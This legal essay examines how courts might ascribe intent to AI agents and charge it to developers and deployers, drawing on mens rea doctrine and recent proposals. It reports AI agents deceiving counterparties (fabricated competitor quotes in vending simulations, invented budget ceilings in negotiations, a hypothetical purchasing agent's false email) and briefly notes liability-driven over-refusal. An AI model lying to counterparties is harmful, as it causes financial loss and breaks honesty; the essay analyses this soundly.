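# Ascribing intention to AI agents by reasonable-person tests, and charging it to developers and deployers

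## How the law uses intent, and why AI agents cause difficulty

In law, a person intends a result when he means to bring it about or, under many rules, when he knows that it is practically certain to follow. Many legal rules depend on intent or a weaker state of mind. For instance, a seller who lies about a car's mileage commits fraud, but one who repeats the last owner's false figure in good faith does not, even though the buyer loses just as much. Lawyers call the state of mind that a rule requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind".

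Legal rules about intent were developed for people and the organisations they run. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing how to reach it and acting through tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. It can send a false message or copy protected work without anyone telling it to or knowing about it. In that case, no human had the state of mind that the rule requires, and the law does not treat the agent as having one.

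Some legal scholars propose that courts judge an AI agent's conduct by objective standards, as if it had intentions, and hold the people who built, deployed or used it responsible on that basis. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, for example, propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. How much this presumption matters depends on the legal rule, because rules differ in the mental state they require.

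### From purpose to strict liability

Judges in common-law countries came to describe most crimes as requiring either "general intent" or "specific intent". *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) recounts how critics have long found both terms vague and confusing. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, instead defines four levels: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five US states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence. Strict liability sits below the four levels and requires no particular state of mind.

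Suppose a man burns down his own barn and a neighbour sleeping inside dies. The man's guilt depends on what was in his head.

| Level | What must be true of the person | The barn fire |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is his conscious object | He wants the neighbour dead |
| Knowledge | He is aware that the result is practically certain | He wants only the insurance money, but he knows the neighbour is inside and cannot get out |
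| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave | He knows that people sometimes sleep there and does not look |
| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk, and his failure to see it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | The thought never crosses his mind, though there is bedding by the door |
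| Strict liability | Nothing about his mind | A bylaw forbids burning any building without a permit, and he wrongly believed he had one |

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness are subjective standards, so a prosecutor must show what the defendant wanted, believed or noticed. Negligence is an objective standard that depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed in the defendant's place. Recklessness also has a small objective element. The defendant must have noticed the risk, but the jury compares his decision to ignore it with the conduct of a law-abiding person.

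Proof of a higher level of culpability also satisfies any rule that requires a lower one. If a statute names no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so proving negligence is not enough. Strict liability applies mainly to "violations", the least serious class of offence. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability* takes the same approach, requiring one of the four mental states for murder, felonies and misdemeanors, while a person can be guilty of a violation without any of them.

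For AI agents, the most important distinction is between recklessness and negligence. A company can be negligent about its software even if nobody there noticed anything wrong, but a court can find recklessness only if someone noticed the risk.

Tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongful injury, uses the word "intent" more broadly than the Code, in which "intentionally" means only "purposely". Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of US tort law, a person intends a consequence if he acts in order to produce it or knows that it is substantially certain to result. The man who burned the barn for the money, knowing that his neighbour was trapped, therefore intended the death in tort, while under the Code he caused it knowingly but not intentionally. The "substantial certainty" branch goes back to *Garratt v. Dailey*, in which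 the Washington Supreme Court explained that a small boy who moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit down could be liable without wanting to hurt her. *Purpose, Belief, and Recklessness* (Sebok, 2001) called this branch a poor solution and urged the Institute not to carry it into the third Restatement, but the Institute kept it.

Tort law also has a milder form of negligence, in which a plaintiff need only show a failure to take reasonable care rather than a gross deviation from it.

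### Inferring, ascribing and replacing

Courts cannot observe a person's mind directly, so they have developed other ways of dealing with intent. Writers on AI often treat three of these as the same, though they differ in how a defendant can respond.

To infer an intention is to conclude, as a matter of fact, that the person had it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites *Morissette v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court refused to treat the theft of government property as a strict liability crime. The Court required criminal intent but accepted that juries ordinarily infer it from the circumstances. Such an inference can be wrong, and a defendant can rebut it by persuading the jury that he honestly believed the property was abandoned.

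Ascribing an intention means treating the person as having it, whether or not he did, so the same evidence of an innocent mind does not help him. Ayres and Balkin cite a comment in the second Restatement of Torts that someone who knows that consequences are certain, or substantially certain, and goes ahead anyway counts in law as having desired them. This example is narrower than the idea it supports, because the law ascribes the desire only after the plaintiff has proved actual knowledge. With an AI agent, whether the system "knows" anything would itself be part of the dispute, so a court would still need a way to establish knowledge.

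A court can also apply a standard of conduct instead of asking about intent. Under negligence law, for example, a driver who runs a red light pays for the damage whatever he intended. Ayres and Balkin call ascribing intent and replacing it with such a standard mirror images of each other. Both can lead to the same award of damages, but a finding of negligence does not satisfy a statute that requires purpose. An ascribed purpose would, if the court accepted the ascription, which makes ascription the more ambitious and more controversial tool.

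The choice of test can decide whether a defendant is liable, as the English civil wrong of deceit shows. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth had issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. But the company needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which later gave it for only parts of the line. The company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares after reading the prospectus, sued five directors. The trial judge found that they had honestly believed the statement. The Court of Appeal still held them liable because they had no reasonable ground for believing it.

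The House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that decision. Deceit requires a false statement that the speaker knows to be false, does not believe, or makes recklessly, without caring whether it is true. The Lords held that carelessness may be evidence of fraud but is not itself fraud. The directors' counsel had distinguished carelessness in making a statement from not caring whether it is true, and argued that only the second is fraudulent. In effect, the Court of Appeal had replaced the question of honest belief with a standard of conduct, whereas the Lords treated conduct only as evidence from which a court could infer what the directors believed.

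Ascribing fraudulent intent to an AI agent therefore requires a step that the House of Lords refused to take against five Victorian directors. The refusal was partly meant to protect personal reputations. Lord Bramwell thought that a charge of fraud on such thin evidence would make "all character precarious". An AI agent has no reputation to lose, but a company or a named manager does, so the same concern applies when a court attributes the agent's supposed fraud to either of them.

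### Three jobs for the reasonable person

Objective standards usually rely on the "reasonable person", an imaginary person of ordinary sense and prudence. Courts use this figure for at least three purposes.

One way the law ascribes intent is to ask what a person's conduct would be taken to mean. Contract law relies on this test. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia case that Gervais and Nay discuss, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because a reasonable person on the other side would have taken his words and conduct as a serious offer, whatever he privately thought.

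The reasonable person can also serve as a forecaster, who judges which results of an act are foreseeable. Ayres and Balkin's presumption depends on this role because it treats foreseeable consequences as intended. In negligence law, the reasonable person is an actor, and everyone must take as much care as that person would.

The three jobs can lead to different answers about the same event. Suppose a delivery driver reverses out of a gateway without looking and hits a cyclist. No observer would think he was trying to hit anyone. A forecaster would have seen that a collision was quite possible, and a careful actor would have checked the mirror. The driver was negligent, but few people would say he meant to hit the cyclist. A test that uses the forecaster's answer to settle the observer's question will treat much ordinary carelessness as intentional.

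### The responsibility gap

All of these tools can be applied only to a person. The Model Penal Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, and an AI agent is none of these. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note that Idaho and Utah have denied personhood to AI by statute, and that a US federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a natural person can be an inventor under patent law. In their account, AI remains property that has no duties and that nobody can sue.

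The humans around the agent may also escape liability. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction and didn't know about the copying. He may also lack the practical ability to supervise it, which one form of copyright liability requires. The developer can argue that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Copyright is an imperfect example because direct infringement requires no intent. The difficulty there is finding a human act close enough to the copying. Intent matters when a plaintiff accuses someone of inducing the infringement or asks for higher damages because it was wilful.

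Andreas Matthias described a philosophical version of this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do and is responsible for the results, but if the machine departs from the manual, its maker is responsible. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagined an adaptive lift that strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost, and a robot pet that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. A responsibility gap exists where nobody has enough control over the machine's actions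 to be justly held responsible for them.

The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily produce such a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Matthias's thesis does look too broad as a claim about law. He treated moral and legal responsibility together for most purposes, but conceded in a footnote that the lift's maker might still be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Negligence can likewise attach to the earlier decision to sell or deploy a system, and strict liability does not require anyone to have predicted the accident.

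But Matthias has a much stronger case where a rule requires knowledge or purpose, because makers who could not have predicted a particular act can hardly have known of it or meant it. The difficulty can arise even if the machine does not keep learning in use. Gervais and Nay point out that current systems form plans and intermediate goals that nobody specified in advance, by processes that even their designers cannot readily inspect.

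### The purchasing agent

An invented case illustrates the gap. A developer builds an AI agent, and a software firm, the deployer, offers it to businesses as a purchasing tool. An employee of a manufacturer that uses the agent tells it only to cut costs. The agent emails a supplier, falsely claiming that a rival has offered a lower price. The supplier drops its price from 100 to 92 dollars a unit on an order of 5,000 units, losing 40,000 dollars. No human at the developer, the deployer or the manufacturer knew of the message.

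The lie is realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5 describes a test by the firm Andon Labs in which the model ran a simulated vending-machine business and falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting lower prices. The agents had instructions to maximise profits or face shutdown, which is heavier pressure than "cut costs". Claude Opus 5 also fabricated competitor quotes in Andon's simulation, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. When Claude Opus 4.6 did much the same earlier in 2026, a journalist at the business magazine Inc. took the invented quotes to suggest that the model had lied intentionally, which is the kind of judgement a reasonable observer would make under a reasonable-person test. The suppliers in these tests were simulated, so no real supplier lost money.

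All three versions of the reasonable-person test give the same result for the purchasing agent. An observer would read the email as a statement of fact made to win a discount, a forecaster would expect the supplier to lower its price, and a careful buyer would have quoted only real offers. If an employee had written the email knowing there was no rival offer, the supplier would have a clear case of deceit, which requires a false statement that the speaker makes knowingly or recklessly and intends the other side to rely on. But the employee made no statement to the supplier, and the staff of the deployer and the developer had never heard of the order. Only the software could have had the required state of mind, and nobody can sue it.

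The supplier may still have a remedy without proving fraud. In *Derry v Peek*, Lord Bramwell mentioned that a material misrepresentation may allow the other side to undo a contract even if it was not fraudulent, provided that the contract can still be undone. If the 5,000 units have already gone into the manufacturer's products, they cannot be returned, and the supplier needs damages instead.

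## Presuming that an AI agent intends the foreseeable results of its acts

The supplier's difficulty in proving deceit is one example of a problem that Ayres and Balkin, both of Yale Law School, want to solve. In their view, today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company could avoid any rule that depends on intent by handing the work to a program. They argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lighten a person's duty.

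Ayres and Balkin propose two rules. Under one of them, when the law requires intention, a court should presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In a shorter version for the Oxford law faculty's blog, they tie this presumption to what the actor knew, which is an important qualification.

The other rule imposes a duty of reasonableness on people. If a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, then the people who design, maintain and implement a program that does the same thing are liable if they acted unreasonably. Any stricter standard already in law, such as strict liability, still applies. For example, a firm that uses AI to look after clients as their fiduciary, meaning someone who must put the client's interests first, still owes them the highest care.

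For some companies, switching to AI would therefore make the law harsher. A salesman who honestly but carelessly tells a customer something false has not committed deceit, as *Derry v Peek* established. If a sales program makes the same false statement because its makers designed it carelessly, the duty of reasonableness makes them liable. Using the program leaves the company in a worse legal position, even if the program makes fewer false statements than its sales staff did. Ayres and Balkin's starting principle required only that using AI not improve the company's legal position.

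They call the two rules mirror images because both ignore what the actor really thought and use an imaginary mind instead. Under the presumption, the imaginary mind is the actor's, and the actor is treated as having wanted the result. Under the duty of reasonableness, it belongs to a hypothetical person, and the court compares the actor's conduct with what that person would have done. The comparison fits a single human actor well, but with an AI agent the presumption applies to the software and the duty applies to the people behind it. A breach of the duty therefore identifies a defendant, while an intention ascribed to the software identifies one only if a further rule connects the software to a person.

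### What the presumption adds to the duty

Ayres and Balkin's own examples suggest that the presumption adds little once the duty is in place. They apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, and in both they rely on whether people designed and used the program reasonably. They write that language models cannot infringe copyright wilfully because they lack intentions, which is hard to reconcile with their proposal to ascribe intentions to programs where necessary. A court could instead presume that a program meant to make any foreseeable copy, and this could matter because US law allows damages of up to 150,000 dollars per work for wilful infringement.

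The presumption would make a difference when everyone had been careful. Suppose a deployer tests its agent thoroughly and installs sensible filters, and the agent still cheats a customer. Nobody has breached the duty of reasonableness, so the customer recovers nothing under it. But if the agent counts as having intended to cheat, and the deployer is liable for the agent's acts as an employer is for an employee's, the customer wins. Ayres and Balkin compare AI companies to principals, who are liable for what their agents do on their behalf, but they also write that companies should meet standards of reasonable care. They do not explain which standard applies to a careful deployer.

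The presumption is also easier for a court to adopt, because it changes only how the court finds that the facts satisfy a statute, not the statute's wording. Judges can make that change without waiting for a legislature, as they did for human defendants.

### The same presumption for people

In the early nineteenth century, English judges developed the presumption that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their actions, for offences in which intention was hard to prove. As Handler recounts in *Criminal Intent in Nineteenth-Century England* (2024), they first used it in forgery cases and later extended it to violence and murder. Defendants could not give sworn evidence until 1898, which made the presumption hard to rebut. It began as a rule of evidence that a defendant could rebut, at least in principle, but by the end of the century some commentators thought that nothing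 could rebut it.

The presumption reached its high point in the House of Lords' *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960). Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich in London with stolen scaffolding clips in his car when a policeman who knew him, Leslie Meehan, told him to pull over. Smith accelerated. Meehan clung to the car for about 130 yards, fell under an oncoming vehicle and died. The prosecution argued only that Smith intended grievous bodily harm, meaning really serious injury, which was enough for murder without an intent to kill. Smith said he had been frightened and had not thought about it.

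The trial judge told the jury to convict if Smith "must as a reasonable man have contemplated" that such harm was likely. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to death. The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced the conviction to manslaughter and the sentence to ten years in prison, because the jury should have considered what Smith himself realised during the few seconds of the drive. The House of Lords restored the murder conviction. Viscount Kilmuir, with whom the other four judges agreed, held that once the jury was sure Smith had aimed an unlawful and voluntary act at someone, "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated". He described the presumption as "merely another way of applying the test of the reasonable man". Only insanity, diminished responsibility or an incapacity to form any intent could rebut the presumption.

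In short, the Court of Criminal Appeal wanted the jury to infer Smith's intention, and the Lords ascribed one to him.

Three years before *Smith*, the High Court of Australia had warned judges in *Smyth v The Queen* not to mention the presumption to juries in cases that required a specific intent, because it was apt to mislead them. In England the Law Commission, the official law reform body, recommended reversing *Smith*. Hansard (1967), the record of parliamentary proceedings, shows that the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, accepted the recommendation in May of that year. It also shows that the House of Commons approved the new clause in July after only a short explanation from the government and one sentence of agreement from the opposition's Quintin Hogg.

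That clause became section 8 of the UK Parliament's *Criminal Justice Act 1967*. Under it, a court or jury need not infer that someone intended or foresaw a result merely because the result was natural and probable. They must decide from all the evidence whether he did. Driving dangerously with a policeman clinging to the car is still strong evidence of intent, and a jury may well find intent on that basis, but the defendant can now answer that he panicked.

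In the United States the objection was constitutional. David Sandstrom, who was eighteen, confessed to killing a woman in Montana in 1976. He was charged with deliberate homicide, which required that he had killed her "purposely or knowingly". His lawyer argued that he had not, because of a personality disorder made worse by alcohol. The judge told the jury that the law presumes "a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts", and the jury convicted. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). The jurors might have thought the instruction required them to find intent, or required Sandstrom to disprove it. Either reading would have relieved the state of its duty to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. An instruction that plainly left the jurors free to draw or reject the inference would not have done so.

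### Whether these objections protect anyone when the actor is software

The English reform protected people from a murder conviction for something they may never have intended, and the American ruling protected them from conviction without proof. Neither concern applies to software, because a program cannot go to prison, has no presumption of innocence, and is not wronged when someone misjudges its intent.

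The same concerns arise when a court charges the agent's ascribed intention to someone else. Suppose a prosecutor accuses a sales manager of fraud, and the judge tells the jury to presume that the manager's AI agent intended to deceive and to treat that intention as the manager's own. The manager is then in Sandstrom's position, and a company might be too. *Sandstrom* relied on *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a criminal price-fixing case in which the Court rejected a trial judge's instruction to presume that firms exchanging price information intended the effect on prices.

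A legislature could avoid the constitutional problem by defining a new offence that does not include intent. *Sandstrom* requires a state to prove the elements of the crime, and if intent were not one of them, a prosecutor would not need to presume it. Civil plaintiffs do not have to prove their claims beyond reasonable doubt, so a presumption about AI agents is much safer in a claim for damages than in a prosecution under an existing criminal statute.

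Even the House of Lords set limits that Ayres and Balkin's version lacks. Kilmuir required an act aimed at someone, expressly to exclude negligence and careless driving. He also required a "real probability" of serious harm, whereas "foreseeable" results can be quite unlikely. If an AI scheduling agent double-books an operating theatre and the hospital cancels a patient's operation, the agent has not aimed any act at that patient. It would therefore not have intended the cancellation under the Lords' test, but it probably would have under Ayres and Balkin's.

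### Liberty and the chilling of speech

Ayres and Balkin treat programs more harshly than Smith or Sandstrom because they think the best justifications for subjective standards are the protection of human liberty and the fear that an objective test will deter innocent and even valuable acts along with culpable ones. One of their examples is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, in some of which he imagined her death. Colorado convicted him under an objective standard, which required only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

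The Court set the judgment aside. It accepted that whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, not on what its author thought. But it held that to punish the author, the state must show he was at least reckless about whether others would take his words as threats. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that speakers may keep quiet about things they have every right to say because they are unsure where the legal line runs, worry that a court will get it wrong, or fear the cost of a lawsuit. Requiring a guilty mind reduces this chilling effect.

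Ayres and Balkin answer that a program exercises no political liberty or personal autonomy and does not censor itself for fear of being sued. They conclude that no consideration in the program's favor outweighs the harm it does to others.

This is right about the program, but people pay the damages. Ayres and Balkin themselves insist that humans are always "the real parties in interest". A developer that has to pay for every foreseeable falsehood will be overcautious, like Kagan's nervous speaker, but on a much larger scale. It may train its model to refuse questions about politicians or accusations of crime, even those the model would have answered accurately. Legal uncertainty and the cost of lawsuits affect companies as much as individuals.

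Ayres and Balkin anticipate part of this. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak, so someone could defend AI speech on behalf of its readers. They reply that the standard of protection is generally the same whether a court considers the rights of speakers or listeners. For instance, a speaker who knowingly lies about a public figure is not excused on the ground that listeners wanted to hear the lie. This example gives their proposal limited support, because that speaker loses when the plaintiff proves a guilty mind. Their proposal would drop that requirement for programs, and listeners might then lose accurate statements along with false ones.

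How much the reply matters depends on what a strict rule would make people stop doing. In *Counterman* the Court noted that commercial speech is less vulnerable to chilling than most other speech. A purchasing agent's emails to suppliers are clearly commercial, and if the rule made companies cautious about quoting rival offers, the public would lose very little. A chatbot that answers voters' questions about candidates is a much harder case. The liberty argument is therefore strong for business dealings but weak for public debate, and also weak wherever a named manager could go to prison, because the manager's liberty is then plainly at stake.

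### A hundred falsehoods in a million messages

The presumption covers only foreseeable consequences, and lawyers will argue about what those are. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law and autonomous AI agents, predicts that developers will claim they could not have foreseen a harm because the agent reached it by a novel or obscure path. It argues that this reasoning puts responsibility in the wrong place. The more generally a harm is described, the easier it is to call foreseeable, and so the more results the agent is presumed to intend. For example, plenty of people could predict that an agent would sooner or later write something false about prices, even if hardly anyone could predict that it would invent a particular bid from a particular rival on a particular day.

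The difficulty is clearest with large numbers. Suppose that one in every 10,000 of an agent's messages contains a falsehood, and that it sends a million messages. The expected number of falsehoods is 100. If the messages are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the total will almost always fall between 70 and 130, and the chance of no falsehoods at all is less than one in 10<sup>43</sup>. But any given message has only a 0.01 per cent chance of containing one, so a forecaster would say that its recipient will almost certainly get the truth.

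If a court looks at each message separately, it will find that the agent intended none of the hundred falsehoods, and the presumption fails just where an agent does the most damage. If the court looks at all the messages together, it may find that the agent intended all hundred, but then the agent's intentions depend on how many messages it sends. A small firm whose agent sends 200 messages has about a 2 per cent chance of at least one falsehood. At around 46,000 messages, the chance reaches 99 per cent. The same false sentence from the same software could therefore count as an accident at a small firm and as deliberate at a large one.

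The same problem arises with people. A construction company that puts up tall buildings for decades can be nearly certain that some workers will die, yet nobody thinks it kills them intentionally. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls this "statistical knowledge" and contrasts it with "individualised knowledge", such as that of a crane operator who can see a man standing under the load. *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) observes that law and ordinary morality treat individualised knowledge as much more blameworthy, finds the difference surprisingly hard to justify, and gives it a qualified defence. A comment in the third *Restatement of Torts* draws a similar line. It limits the "substantial certainty" form of intent to cases where the harm will befall a particular victim, or someone in a small class of people within a localised area. A million recipients of business email are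 neither a particular victim nor a small, localised class, so statistics alone would not make any of the hundred falsehoods intentional by the standard that tort law uses for people.

A better way to pick out the falsehoods is to make the forecast when the agent sends each message. The figure of 0.01 per cent is the chance before the agent has written anything. Once it has written a message with an invented price, the message is certainly false, and the recipient may well act on it. Each of the hundred false messages then has a foreseeable harmful result, and the other 999,900 do not. The presumption now gives a sensible answer, whatever the size of the business. But this works only if the agent in some sense knows, when it sends the message, that the price is invented. Foreseeable harm alone is not enough to show intention, because a person who passes on a wrong price in good faith also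 sends a message that will mislead.

The deployer's position is different because it sees the error rate and not the individual messages. If it has measured the rate and carries on, it has consciously accepted a risk, and a court could find it reckless without ascribing intention to anyone, provided that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. Whether the risk was unjustifiable depends partly on what it would cost to reduce. Suppose each falsehood costs its victim 40,000 dollars, as in the purchasing agent's case. The hundred falsehoods then cost 4 million dollars, or 4 dollars for every message sent, and a check that caught half of them would be worth up to 2 dollars a message. Ayres and Balkin reach a similar conclusion on copyright. They describe AI programs as creating a risk of infringement "at scale", and they would apply a duty of reasonableness, judging a company by its efforts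 to reduce that risk instead of arguing over each output.

### The presumption and the purchasing agent

Anyone could have foreseen that the supplier would cut its price after reading the purchasing agent's email. Under the presumption, the agent therefore intended the supplier to rely on the message, which satisfies one of the requirements of deceit.

The presumption does not satisfy the rest. If the rival's offer had been real, the supplier would have cut its price and lost the same amount, and the presumption would treat the agent as having intended that loss too, even though the bargaining would have been lawful. The email was wrongful because it was false, and its falsity is not a consequence of sending it, so a presumption about consequences cannot show that the agent knew the offer did not exist. Kilmuir's test had the same limit, because the jury first had to establish what Smith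 knew about his situation, above all that a policeman was hanging on to his car.

If the agent had instead found an old price list from the rival and misread it as a current offer, the supplier's reaction would have been just as foreseeable, so the presumption would give the same result. But a human buyer who misread the list would have made an honest mistake, while one who invented an offer would have committed fraud. Ayres and Balkin's qualification about the state of the actor's knowledge could separate the two cases, but only if a court can determine what an AI agent knows.

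The duty of reasonableness avoids that question. A deployer would have trouble defending its decision to sell a purchasing agent without any check on the offers it cites if it knew that AI agents had invented competing quotes in Andon Labs' tests. The manufacturer, which only told the agent to cut costs, has a better defence, though a court might expect it to look at what the agent was sending in its name. If the deployer installed a reasonable check and the agent got past it, the supplier would again need to show what the agent knew, and could do so only from the agent's own records and behaviour.

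## Reading an intention from what the agent does and writes

A court can infer what an AI agent knew or was trying to do from what it did and from any reasoning it wrote down along the way. In a white paper published by the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics in May 2026, Gervais and Nay argue in detail for relying on conduct. They say that AI agents now behave in ways that would lead a court to find intention in a person, and that a court can treat this behaviour as intentional without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

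### Intent as a tool for allocating responsibility

Gervais and Nay see legal intent as a tool, and deny that it was ever simply a report of what went on in someone's head. Contract law uses it to tell binding promises from jokes, criminal law uses it to grade blame, and tort law uses it to single out conduct that calls for wider liability and fewer defences. On their view, the question for an AI agent is whether treating its conduct as intentional would serve those purposes. The philosopher John Searle argued that any meaning in a computer's internal states comes from its designers. Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never required an entity's intentions to originate with it, since a company's intentions come from its staff.

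Some legal rules already let courts find knowledge or intent without looking for it in the defendant's own thoughts. Courts count an employee's state of mind as the company's, and sometimes add together what several employees knew. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, they treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it.

These rules support less than Gervais and Nay need, because each starts from a real human mind. Every fact that the court adds to the company's knowledge is one that some employee knew. The Model Penal Code's version of wilful blindness covers only a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true and does not actually believe it is false. No human had that awareness about the purchasing agent's email. Contract law is a better precedent, because the court in *Lucy v. Zehmer* went by outward appearance alone. But it did so to protect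 a buyer who had taken an offer seriously, and it did not have to decide whether the seller deserved blame.

Gervais and Nay separate three layers of analysis so that their argument does not become a case for robot rights. Status concerns whether an AI system is a legal person, and they think it should not be. Attribution concerns how the law assigns intent and responsibility for what the system does. Governance covers practical measures such as regulation, insurance and compensation funds. Under this scheme the purchasing agent is not a legal person, but its email can still count as an intentional misstatement for which a company must pay.

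Gervais and Nay argue that legally recognising software's intentions does not amount to making it a person. Personhood brings many legal consequences at once, whereas a court can find intent for a tort claim without finding it for a criminal charge, and without giving the software any right to sue or own property. Responsibility also stays with people and companies. In criminal law, they refuse to attribute intent to the AI system itself, because punishment requires someone capable of bearing blame.

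This answer is convincing but incomplete. Attribution involves deciding both whether the agent's conduct counts as intentional and who must answer for it. A court could be wrong about the intention even if it holds the right party responsible.

### Five factors, and what they are evidence of

Gervais and Nay want courts to weigh five factors when deciding whether to ascribe intention to an AI agent: autonomy and initiative, goal persistence, inducement of reliance, opacity, and deployment context. They set no weights and no threshold.

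Goal persistence is the evidence closest to ordinary proof of intent. A burglar who finds the door locked, tries the window and then fetches a ladder plainly wants to get in. An agent that changes its method after every setback but keeps the same objective shows similar evidence of intent.

Autonomy concerns the gap between what a human asked for and what the agent did. An agent given a broad instruction, such as negotiating the best available terms, has to choose its own tactics. Gervais and Nay think that the wider this gap is, the stronger the case for treating the behaviour as more than an extension of the instruction. The gap helps to show that the user did not choose the tactic. But a malfunctioning agent also strays far from its instructions, so autonomy is useful evidence only when something else suggests that the agent was pursuing an aim.

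Inducement of reliance mostly concerns how people respond to an agent. Users will trust a chatbot that simulates sympathy, and this may be a good reason to make the developer pay when the trust turns out to be misplaced, but it is poor evidence of what the chatbot intended. Deployment context is also poor evidence of intention. Gervais and Nay would lower the bar for finding intention in finance, health care and education, and wherever children use a system, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a chatbot and a teenager's death. The same message from the same software could then count as intentional in a hospital but not in a warehouse.

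Opacity is the hardest factor to justify as a sign of intention. Gervais and Nay argue that demanding proof of a specific human intention lets everyone escape liability when even the designers cannot reconstruct why a system acted as it did. They would allow courts to draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing explanation would have hurt the party that failed to provide it. This is fair to a deployer that deleted its records or never kept any, but much harsher on one that kept every record and still cannot explain what happened. Gervais and Nay describe opacity as a structural feature of these systems, with no technical fix in prospect. If courts could draw the inference whenever a model is opaque, they could draw it against nearly every deployer, which comes close to strict liability.

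Suppose a hospital's warm, reassuring chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, and nobody can work out why. Reliance, opacity and context all count towards intention, although nothing suggests that the chatbot was trying to hurt anyone. Gervais and Nay would accept this result, because they say the factors justify attributing intention for a particular legal purpose and do not establish it as a fact. But the mix of factors is awkward for a defendant, because evidence of an honest mistake can rebut an intention inferred from persistence or autonomy, but not one ascribed because the patient was vulnerable or the model opaque.

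### Fifty coding trials and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether current agents show the behaviour that courts associate with purpose. In one, they told an agent to build a small web server that other programs could use after logging in. The test environment then introduced failures, including missing software components, file permission errors, network port conflicts and a configuration file that was corrupted partway through. They ran fifty trials, randomly varied the order and severity of the failures, and logged the agent's reasoning and actions.

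The agent never switched to a different objective in any of the fifty trials. It rarely repeated a command that had failed, and usually tried another approach. When it gave up, it acknowledged the obstacle rather than substituting an easier task. It completed the task more often under the most extreme conditions, with all four kinds of failure at once, than under mild ones. Gervais and Nay think this happened because small fixes were hopeless in those trials, so the agent abandoned its tools altogether. In some cases it changed programming language or wrote its own cryptographic code. In several trials that counted as failures, the agent had written complete code that would have run without the injected faults. Gervais and Nay compare this with the criminal law of attempts, under which a person can intend a crime that circumstances make impossible.

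In only fifty trials, an agent that changed its goal 6 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no change. The design is a greater limitation, because the failures made the goal harder to reach but the agent had no competing goal. The result shows that the agent keeps working on an assigned, lawful task, which is also what its developers trained it to do.

The other experiment is closer to the case of the purchasing agent. In each of a hundred sessions, two AI agents negotiated a software licence. One had instructions to minimise cost, maximise flexibility and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. Every session ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds, and the contracts contained terms that appeared in neither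 side's instructions.

The agents also misled each other. They opened with extreme demands, invented budget ceilings and claimed cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude that misrepresentation is a predictable by-product of giving an agent a broad mandate to bargain, rather than a rare malfunction.

An extreme opening demand is ordinary haggling and need not involve a false statement. The invented budget ceilings are more serious, but the simulation makes them hard to interpret. Nobody had told the buying agent its budget, so an agent that named a figure may have been filling in a missing detail of its role. A better experiment would give the agent a true budget, such as 100,000 dollars, and count how often it claimed a lower one. The purchasing agent's case is different because whether the rival made an offer is a matter of fact.

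Gervais and Nay add that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed the experiments, ran them and did the first evaluation of the results, all with little human steering. They present this as further evidence of autonomy. A court asked to rely on the findings would want to know how much of the classification a person had checked.

The negotiation results are more useful for making a case against deployers than for proving what any particular agent intended. A company that has read them cannot easily claim surprise when its own bargaining agent makes something up, a point Gervais and Nay make when they discuss recklessness.

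### Scoring how intentional a system is

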